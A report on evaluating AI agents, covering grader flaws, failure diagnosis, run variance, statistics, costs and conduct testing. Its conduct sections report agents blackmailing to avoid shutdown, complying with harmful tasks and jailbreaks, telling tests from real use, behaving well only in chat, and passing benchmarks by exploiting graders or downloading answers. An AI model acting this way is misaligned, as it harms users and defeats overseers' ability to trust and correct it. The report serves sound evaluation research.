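| OSWorld, browser tasks | websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | one agent's score is 28 points too low |

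On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, lower than an agent that did nothing. When a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed, the agent should refuse. But the grader checked only that the booking stayed the same, so an agent that never replied got the same score as one that had read the rules and refused.

Zhu and colleagues then applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. One type of attack uses a database command called SLEEP to make the site pause, and the grader searched the database log for that word. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, whether or not the site paused. This fault alone had raised scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault because agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often in trial runs. The agents were reaching a forbidden server directly instead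 of making the website do it.

An evaluator can catch many such faults before testing any model. *Back to Basics* (2026), which tests web agents, makes three trial cases from each recording of a person completing a task. The full recording should pass, while an empty episode and the recording cut off just before the last required step should both fail. The empty episode would have exposed the problem with τ-bench. The shortened recording is a harder test because it catches a grader that checks only the early parts of a task.

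These cases all come from people, and agents fail in ways that people don't. *Back to Basics* therefore also compared two automatic graders, a vision-language model and a set of hand-written checks, on the agents' episodes. A person then judged 120 episodes without seeing either grader's verdict. The sample deliberately included many episodes on which the graders disagreed, since at least one had to be wrong.

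An audit should cover passes as well as failures. Dong and colleagues audited only recorded failures, so they could not have found an agent that passed by doing nothing. Their work also shows that a log has to contain screenshots. Two language models judged every run with screenshots and then again without them. Without screenshots, one judge changed 12 verdicts and the other 13. The number of runs they detected as wrongly scored failures fell from 14 to 8 for one and from 10 to 6 for the other.

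### Sorting failures by cause

After setting aside faulty verdicts, Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 genuine failures in their audit by the earliest mistake that made success impossible. Poor checking of results accounted for 39.3% and poor planning for 35.2%. Only 13.9% were errors in carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking in the wrong place. The most common single failure, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

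Labels for the cause of a failure are less reliable than verdicts on whether a run failed. The two language models agreed well on the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their kappa on the cause was only 0.41. It is often hard to tell whether an agent repeated a click because it had no other plan or because it hadn't noticed that nothing happened. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to where to look for problems.

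A program could find the repeated clicks without a judge by searching the log for the same action followed by the same screen. Dong and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. The search would also flag agents that were sensibly waiting for a page to load.

### What the mazes revealed

Guruprasad and colleagues instead built possible causes of failure into the simulator. Their mazes are grids from 8 × 8 to 14 × 14 cells, and the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up or operate an object, or declare that it is done. A maze can contain keys and doors, switches and gates, chains in which one mechanism blocks access to the next, and decoys such as a key that fits nothing. The designers can add or remove each one separately, so if success drops when they add a switch, the switch is the likely reason.

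Keys and switches are particularly useful to compare. Both are easy to use, but a key has the same colour as its door, and every model's training data includes text about keys. A switch appears as a circle on the floor, and nothing in the picture connects it with its gate, so the agent has to stand on it, operate it and see what changes.

The models solved 6 of the 45 episodes that had no switch and none of the 105 that had one. Across those 105 episodes, they used the "operate" action 132 times, which opened 15 doors and flipped two switches. In 38 episodes, the agent stood on a working switch, where one more action would have opened the gate. The one maze that Kimi solved required a key, a door, a second key and a second door in the right order, so it could complete a sequence of steps.

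Long mazes were also a problem, and the models solved none that needed more than 45 actions. Over all 150 episodes, the length of the shortest solution explained 17% of the variation in progress, more than any other property of the maze. Among the mazes that needed 45 actions or fewer, length explained about 1% and the number of gates explained about 25%. It seems that these models failed on long mazes whatever the mazes contained, and that switches and gates mattered most in shorter ones.

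Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models fail to discover what unfamiliar objects do. The evidence is consistent with this, but it comes from one unfamiliar object, drawn in one way, in a test that used only pictures. A model may have walked across the circle that represents the switch without recognizing it as an object. A simple check would be to draw the switch as a lever in the same colour as its gate. If the models then used it, they had probably failed before because they lacked a visual clue to what it was, not because they were unable to operate a switch.

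The models also failed in different ways.

| Model | Mazes solved, out of 50 | What it did as episodes went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | drove into walls, which took up more than half of the last 30 actions in 41 of its 46 failures |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | went back over old ground more and more: revisits made up 2.7% of its actions in the opening quarter of an episode and 21.2% in the final quarter |
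| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | turned on the spot, while the share of steps that reached a new cell fell from 24.5% to 2.4% |

A success rate would show only that all three models did badly, but a developer would want to treat them differently. A message about collisions might help Claude, and a record of visited cells might help Kimi, though neither remedy has been tested. Claude also reasoned less after a move that changed nothing (a median of 234 tokens) than after a move that brought progress (579). A pattern in the last moves isn't necessarily what caused the failure. For example, Claude may have started driving into walls only after it ran out of other approaches.

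### Reading 160 replays

When a simulator has no oracle, someone has to read what the agents did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The analysts wrote down the correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning. A person then checked the findings.

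In the most common failure, the model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by step 4, and had observed another key pouring the paint by step 6. It never connected the two observations, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching combinations of keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

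The third kind of failure shows that a model can earn progress points while misunderstanding the game. Opus completed level 1 of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter in level 1, but level 2 required the real rule, and Opus kept its theory and never recovered.

ARC Prize also found a difference between the two models that their scores don't show. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, for example, it recognized that the game mirrored its movements but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

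GPT-5.5's official score comes from the standard test, but the model did not return its reasoning there, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate mode that asked for fuller explanations. The analysis uses replays from that second run. Asking a model to explain itself at every turn may change how it plays, so the analysis may not exactly describe how GPT-5.5 played in the scored test.

### When the fault lies in the harness

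ARC Prize's analysis led OpenAI to read GPT-5.6 Sol's replays. OpenAI traced much of the model's poor play to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move.

This casts doubt on part of the earlier diagnosis. A player that forgets the reasons for each move will keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do. The replays can't show whether GPT-5.5 was indecisive or had lost its earlier conclusions. Opus's failures are harder to explain this way, because its wrong theories persisted from one turn to the next.

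To tell whether the harness or the model caused a failure, an evaluator can read the exact prompt for the turn where the agent went wrong. If the agent discovered on turn 4 that a key turns the bucket, and that fact is missing from the prompt for turn 30, the harness has lost it. If the fact is there and the model doesn't use it, the model is the more likely cause. The evaluator can then restore any missing information, rerun the same games with the same model, and check whether that kind of failure becomes less common. Without such a rerun, the evaluator can describe the failure from the replay but hasn't established its cause.

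## Repeating runs and making the result reproducible

A rerun can test an explanation for a failure only if the evaluator knows how much results vary when nothing has changed, and they can vary a lot. In one expense task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and a Gemini model scored 0.10 in their first runs. In their third runs, the Qwen model scored 0.10 and the Gemini model scored 0.70. Someone who ran the task only once could have concluded that either model was far better, depending on the run.

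### Where the variation comes from

| Source | Can the evaluator fix it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's random choices | yes | set the seeds and publish them |
| Sampling from the model | only partly | repeat the episodes |
| Changes behind a provider's interface | only if the provider offers dated versions | rerun a few tasks at the start and end of the test |
| Memory, processors and time limits | yes, on the evaluator's own machines | publish the limits |
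| The provider's speed and errors | no | log them and spread the runs over several days |
| Live websites | only by replacing them with copies | record the dates, or block access |

Two episodes that start from the same seed can still end up with different luck. Many simulators draw their random numbers from a single sequence as they are needed. If an agent starts an extra fight that uses two of these numbers, every later event gets a different number than it would have in the other run. A designer can prevent this by giving each kind of event its own sequence. Evaluators also need many seeds, since an agent may happen to do well on one level.

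Sampling is harder to control, because a model's replies can vary between runs even at temperature zero, when it should always choose the most probable next token. A provider's server handles many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

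Providers also change models without telling anyone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that Together AI, which hosts open models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version on the day that version was released, but kept the old name. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other providers, could by default send one call to a copy of a model stored in four-bit numbers and the next to an eight-bit copy. Evaluators can avoid this variation in precision by specifying the provider and the precision. They can't prevent a provider from changing the version unannounced, though they may be able to detect it.

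The content of live websites changes, and agents can also find published solutions on them. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave coding agents web access, and the agent downloaded the published solution in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model.

### How much results vary between runs

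The best measurements of variation between runs come from coding agents, which work in a code repository. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a real software project and automated tests check the repair. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature zero.

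In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. Two single runs of the same agent will therefore differ by two points or more about a third of the time, so a two-point gain based on one run of each agent is very weak evidence of progress.

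An average score can also stay steady across runs while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times and got an average score of 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An evaluator who reads one failed trajectory may therefore be studying a failure that wouldn't happen in another run.

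Newer models also vary between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Repeating a run with the same setup changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, or about six of the 45. Swapping one commercial or open-source coding harness for another changed the same share. In the *ARC-AGI-3* results, by contrast, the choice of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 to 80 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, but most differences between coding harnesses are much smaller.

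### Hardware and lost episodes

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how much the machines running an evaluation can affect its results. The company ran the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down any task that exceeded its stated allowance, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times the allowance and to 0.5% with no limit.

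The success rate was six points higher with no memory limit than with the strictest one, but most of that gain did not come from preventing crashes. Tripling the strictest limit removed most of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised success by almost four points, although errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let agents solve tasks in new ways, such as installing large statistics libraries instead of writing the calculations by hand.

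A memory limit is part of the task, and evaluators should choose it deliberately. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task its stated allowance and setting the shutdown limit higher, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end the run. It also advises being sceptical of leads of less than three percentage points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Its staff noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers were busier at some hours, but they haven't measured this.

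Evaluators also need a rule for episodes that fail because of infrastructure problems. Liu and Han exclude these episodes but score attempts that reach a time or step limit as usual. Excluding infrastructure failures can inflate a score. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and six of its failures are infrastructure crashes on tasks it would have failed anyway. Excluding those six raises its score from 60% to 64%.

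Counting every lost episode as a failure unfairly lowers the agent's score, especially when the provider was at fault. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some agents fail silently when a provider limits their requests, and the harness then records a wrong answer. The best remedy is to rerun lost episodes under a rule written in advance. When that isn't possible, the evaluator can report the range of scores the lost episodes could produce. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing tasks could change a score on the full set by up to 4.6 points.

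### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose an agent completes 30 of 50 tasks, with one run of each. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger kind of work, the standard error of its 60% success rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. That is about 14 points, so the agent's true success rate on such work could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

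Comparing two agents takes many more tasks. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their true success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent episodes for each agent. For 60% and 65% this gives roughly 1,500. Few simulators have that many tasks.

Giving both agents the same tasks helps because the evaluator can ignore tasks on which they get the same result. McNemar's test does this by comparing the number of tasks only the first agent solved with the number only the second solved. If the agents get different results on 15% of tasks, about 460 shared tasks are enough to detect a five-point difference. If they get different results on 30%, the evaluator needs about 930.

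Liu and Han's figures are similar. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, but with 45 tasks they would have detected a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

### Why repeated runs don't replace new tasks

An evaluator with only 50 tasks could reach 1,500 episodes by running each task 30 times, but the episodes wouldn't be independent. If an agent doesn't understand how switches work, 30 attempts at the same switch maze will mostly produce the same failure and won't show how it handles other mazes.

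Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ<sub>b</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(*nT*)

where σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. The share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, σ<sub>b</sub>²/(σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²), is called the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if each task always has the same result, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task.

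On GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and calculations, the intraclass correlation measured with 64 runs per question ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The intervals below are for an agent with a 60% success rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
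| 50 | 5 | 250 | ±10.5 points |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | ±9.8 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | ±6.1 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |

Using five times as many tasks more than halves the interval, whereas using 30 times as many runs narrows it by only about four points. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that treats every run as independent. For 50 tasks with 30 runs each, it would produce an interval of ±2.5 points, about a quarter of the correct width.

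An evaluator may care only about these 50 tasks, for example because they are the exact jobs a company wants to automate. Then only the variation between runs matters, and 30 runs of each task give an interval of about ±1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues also assume a fixed set of tasks when they calculate that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a one-point gain about 36.

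When the data contain repeated runs, an evaluator can calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap. For 50 tasks, a program draws 50 at random from the list, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each task drawn. It averages their scores, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. To compare two agents, it calculates the difference between their average scores in each draw.

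Guruprasad and colleagues used this method for their mazes and kept the three models' episodes on each maze together. On mazes needing 30 actions or fewer, average progress was 0.29, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The interval is wide because the 39 episodes came from only 13 mazes.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about unfamiliar games, the evaluator should resample whole games rather than levels, because the levels of one *ARC-AGI-3* game share the same mechanics.

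### At least one success, or success every time

Repeated runs are also useful for measuring reliability. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend two measures alongside the average success rate. The first, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task on which each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, eight attempts give

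pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 100%  and  pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

To estimate these measures from *m* recorded runs, of which *c* succeeded, the evaluator considers every way of choosing *k* of the runs. If six of ten runs succeeded and *k* is 2, there are 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%. Both failed in six pairs, so at least one run succeeded in the other 39, and pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%.

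Evaluators should compute pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average the results, because agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 (the chance that all eight runs succeed) of 43%. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its pass^8 and pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds) are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the outcome.

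Real agents fall between these extremes.

| Model and harness | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same chance on every task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 less than 1%.

For an agent that handles customers without supervision, pass^*k* is the better measure, because each customer needs the right answer the first time. For code or mathematical proofs, pass@*k* makes sense if a program can check each attempt and keep one that works. It also makes sense for dangerous tasks that an attacker could try repeatedly and needs to complete only once. But pass@*k* overstates how useful an agent is when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded, or when a failed attempt does lasting damage, such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

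### What runs cost

Evaluators seldom repeat runs, mainly because of cost. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to test agents from different developers with shared software. It runs hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours, and it logs every call to a model. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 episodes in all, for about $40,000. An evaluation averaged $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, a set of web tasks. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

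Even with that budget, they ran most combinations only once. They found, for instance, that more reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is good evidence that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help, but the individual comparisons are less certain. One benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the confidence interval for each score extends up to 14 points either way.

The shared logs were at least as valuable as the scores. With a language model's help, Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents had found a benchmark's answers online. They also discovered that one harness for τ-bench included test tasks among its worked examples, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Maintainers of a shared platform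 can fix such faults for all its users at once, but a fault that nobody notices will also affect all of them.

Testing leading models on long games costs far more. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on *ARC-AGI-3* cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and about $359,000 in total. The semi-private set has 55 games, so each run cost roughly $315 to $905 per game.

At those prices, 1,500 games would cost between $470,000 and $1.4 million per model, and ARC Prize doesn't have that many games. With 55 games, a score of 62.7% has a margin of error of up to 13 points as an estimate of performance on other games of the same kind. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness could be partly due to which games are in the set. Game-by-game results for both models would give a better estimate of how much.

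For the price of the 12 Astra runs, ARC Prize could have repeated the best-scoring set-up 19 times. Testing 12 set-ups once each was more informative because the gaps between the two harnesses were large. Most evaluators should likewise spend money on new tasks before repeat runs. A reasonable compromise is to run every task once, then run a random fifth of them four more times. This costs about 1.8 times as much as running every task once and gives an estimate of how much the agent's results vary between runs.

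### What to publish

Published results should include token use as well as success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the choice of harness could change the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by no more than eight points. They recommend publishing token use, response times and the full harness specification with every comparison.

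Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder to check or build on. Held-out tasks are a justified exception, and their trajectories must also stay private because they reveal the tasks. The evaluator can still publish everything else, along with complete trajectories from a few public tasks. Trajectories are especially important for models that run only on a provider's servers, because nobody can repeat the test once the provider withdraws the model.

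| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Versions | the model's dated name, provider and reasoning effort; the exact releases of the harness, simulator, tasks and scoring code; the dates of the runs |
| Seeds | every simulator seed, and the model's temperature and other sampling settings |
| Prompts | the full text, including tool descriptions, worked examples and any advice |
| Parser | the code, and the rules for invalid actions and retries |
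| Limits | actions, tokens, time and spending; memory and processors, and what happens when a task exceeds them; network access |
| Runs | the number of tasks and of runs per task; every lost, repeated or excluded episode, with the reason |
| Results | the outcome of each run of each task; the confidence interval and the unit used for resampling |
| Trajectories | every observation, reply, tool call and action, any reasoning the provider reveals, and the simulator's final state |
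| Cost | tokens, price and elapsed time per episode, including failed episodes and retries |

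## Testing conduct as well as skill

A skill score measures how well an agent does a task when it tries. For some tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, an evaluator also needs to know whether the agent would try. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do, from its propensities, or how it tends to behave. They often test propensities by describing a situation in a questionnaire and asking the model what it would do.

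### Separating willingness from ability

A single score can mix conduct and skill. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 110 harmful tasks, each in four versions, with simulated tools such as an email program that sends nothing. The harm score gives partial credit for each step the agent completes. The benchmark also includes a harmless version of each task.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
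|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Requests refused | 70.5% | 85.2% |
| Harm score when the agent did not refuse | 45.7% | 91.0% |
| Score on the harmless versions | 44.3% | 82.0% |

Llama refused less often than Claude, but their harm scores were about the same because Llama did the tasks worse. Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the required format, which partly explains the weaker performance. If Llama became as skilled as Claude and refused no more often than before, its harm score would rise to about 27%. A conduct test should therefore report refusals separately and include harmless tasks that measure skill.

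Tests like this need tools, tasks and graders, so a questionnaire is quicker to set up, cheaper to run and easier to score. TrustLLM is a widely cited example. In one of its items, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

### Why an answer may not predict an action

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how safely agents behave. Psychologists who use a questionnaire to measure extraversion have to show that people with high scores behave in a more extraverted way. A safety questionnaire needs the same kind of support, known as construct validity.

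In one example, a questionnaire tells a model that it works inside an AI company, which will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. It adds that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of office material, including messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update and a folder of installation instructions. None of it would mention copying or point out that there is a decision to make.

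The questionnaire and the agent's task have very different inputs and possible outputs. The questionnaire accepts a yes or a no, while the agent would have to assemble a series of commands, each of which might look harmless. The agent would also see what each command did and adjust its plan. The internal processing differs too, because a harness can prompt the model to plan and can store its notes, whereas a model usually answers a questionnaire item once, with no memory of earlier events.

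An answer could still predict behaviour if the model responded to a described situation as it would to a real one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt this, since models can often tell the two apart. Alternatively, the model could predict its own behaviour, but it would have to know what it would do and report it honestly. They add that models often change their answers when the wording changes slightly. If a model predicts under one wording that it would copy itself and under another that it would not, one of the predictions must be wrong.

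That objection is less serious if conduct itself varies. An agent might copy itself in 30% of episodes, and an evaluator could compare that rate with the share of "yes" answers across many wordings of the question. The main argument doesn't depend on this point, since it shows only that evaluators need evidence before they treat answers as predictions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that whether answers predict conduct is still an open question.

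The spatial questions in *AgentVQA* ranked 12 models almost as the simulators did, which is some evidence that question-based tests can predict skill in simulators. An equivalent check for conduct would test the same models with both a questionnaire and matching simulator episodes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest trying a conduct test on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. If the test doesn't detect the fault, a good score on it is weak evidence of good conduct.

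### The same request in chat and to an agent

The best evidence for a gap comes from studies that put similar harmful requests to a model in chat and to an agent built on it. For *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 pairs of requests. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would add an address to send it to.

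GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, but the other six agents attempted between 10% and 25%. The increase from chat to browser agent depends heavily on the model, and it was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Models that had imitation tools but no browser refused about as reliably as ordinary chatbots. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat request made Gemini 1.5 more compliant but had little effect on the other models. Neither tools nor long prompts alone explain the gap. The researchers suspect that safety training included too few agent tasks.

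The harness may also have contributed. In some trajectories the model wrote that it could not help, the harness called it again, and a few turns later it began the task. If a model has a 10% chance of complying each time it is called, it would comply in 10% of single-reply chats but at least once in 65% of ten-turn episodes. A deployed agent might be called just as many times, so the harm could be real, but part of the difference would come from the number of calls.

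Andriushchenko and colleagues found a smaller gap. They rewrote some of their agent tasks as chat requests that needed no tools, and tested both versions with and without a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Share of requests refused | Agent | Chat | Agent, with jailbreak | Chat, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
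| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

Without the jailbreak, all four models refused more often in chat than as agents, by 23 percentage points for GPT-4o and seven for each Claude model. The paper describes the comparison as covering 76 tasks, but the percentages match counts out of 44, so each seven-point gap would be three requests. With the jailbreak, the gap was still 23 points for GPT-4o and grew to more than 30 for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat.

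Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say this study shows that models usually refuse in chat but often comply as agents. That fairly describes GPT-4o, but the Claude agents still refused more than 80% of the plain requests.

Neither study used a questionnaire. A chatbot asked to write a fraudulent email either writes it or doesn't, so this request also tests conduct. The results show that a model's conduct can change with its harness, but they don't test whether its statements about its conduct are accurate. A researcher could test that by asking each model whether it would carry out the browser tasks and then giving it the tasks. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the gap may have changed since.

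Safety training may also improve a model's chat answers without making it a safer agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the training had worked. Because the model was misaligned to begin with, the result shows that such a gap can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

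### A game with a menu

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, as a set of text stories that adapt as an agent pursues goals by choosing actions from a menu. In one scene, a character called Jess holds the player at gunpoint and demands help. The player can agree, pretend to agree while planning to work against her, or choose to be thrown into the mines.

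Labels on the actions record harm and unethical behaviour along the way, as well as progress in the game. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the formula for power-seeking as

power = (1/*k*) Σᵢ Σₜ (*e* + *m* + *w* + *s*)

where the sums cover every scene *t* in each of *k* playthroughs. The four letters stand for the power that the scene involves in the form of physical energy, money, influence over others' well-being and social influence. A playthrough is a trajectory, and the score depends on where the agent's choices lead it.

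By this report's definitions, MACHIAVELLI is a simulator, because each choice affects what comes next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young nevertheless class it as a questionnaire, because each scene is a short description with ready-made answers. They are right about the inputs and outputs. The menu even labels the lie as a lie, which an office computer would not do. The internal processing, however, depends on the harness, which could let the model plan and keep notes.

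The game therefore gives better evidence than separate questions do of how an agent trades ethics against success over many choices. The survey reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical limits were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. The game is weaker evidence about whether an agent would lie to a customer, because lying to an armed character in a story may just be good play.

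### Hazards that the agent creates

Household simulators allow a wider range of actions and can test whether agents carry out harmless requests safely. *IS-Bench* (2025) gives agents ordinary chores in which their own actions can create a hazard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 161 scenarios and 388 risks in IS-Bench.

*IS-Bench* scores both the result and whether the agent took each precaution at the right point. Suppose an agent has to heat and serve soup. If it leaves the hob on while setting the table and turns it off only at the end, the final state is correct, and a grader that checked only that state would miss the danger. A question with a photograph of the lit hob would reveal the hazard to the agent.

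Prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer chores. An evaluator should report both safety and chore completion, since an agent that does nothing would create no hazards.

Other household tests use instructions that are themselves dangerous. In SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous tasks, agents rejected only 5–10% of such instructions. AGENTSAFE scores perception, planning and execution separately, and found that even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused. Agents in NetHack show a similar gap between what they know and what they do.

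### Staged scenes

Conduct tests have to give an agent an opportunity to misbehave, and the scenario can look contrived. When an agent in *AgentHarm* searches for a forged passport, the simulated search tool returns two sites, one named "passportforger". A model might reasonably infer that no real passport is involved. It could then comply because nothing is at stake, or refuse because its answer is probably being graded, so it isn't clear whether the test would overstate or understate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

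A staged scene also cannot show how often a similar opportunity would arise at work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite tests by Lynch and colleagues in which agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. That rate is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often agents would resort to blackmail in ordinary office work.

A test that finds no misconduct also needs careful interpretation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to help with some of the work. Serious misconduct can matter even if it is rare. If an agent misbehaved an average of once per 1,000 episodes, a test of 300 episodes would have only about a 26% chance of catching it.

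### How well models recognize a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured in *EvalDetectBench* whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from a live service. A record's score was the share of replies that called it a test.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, and Google's models improved from 0.76 to 0.87.

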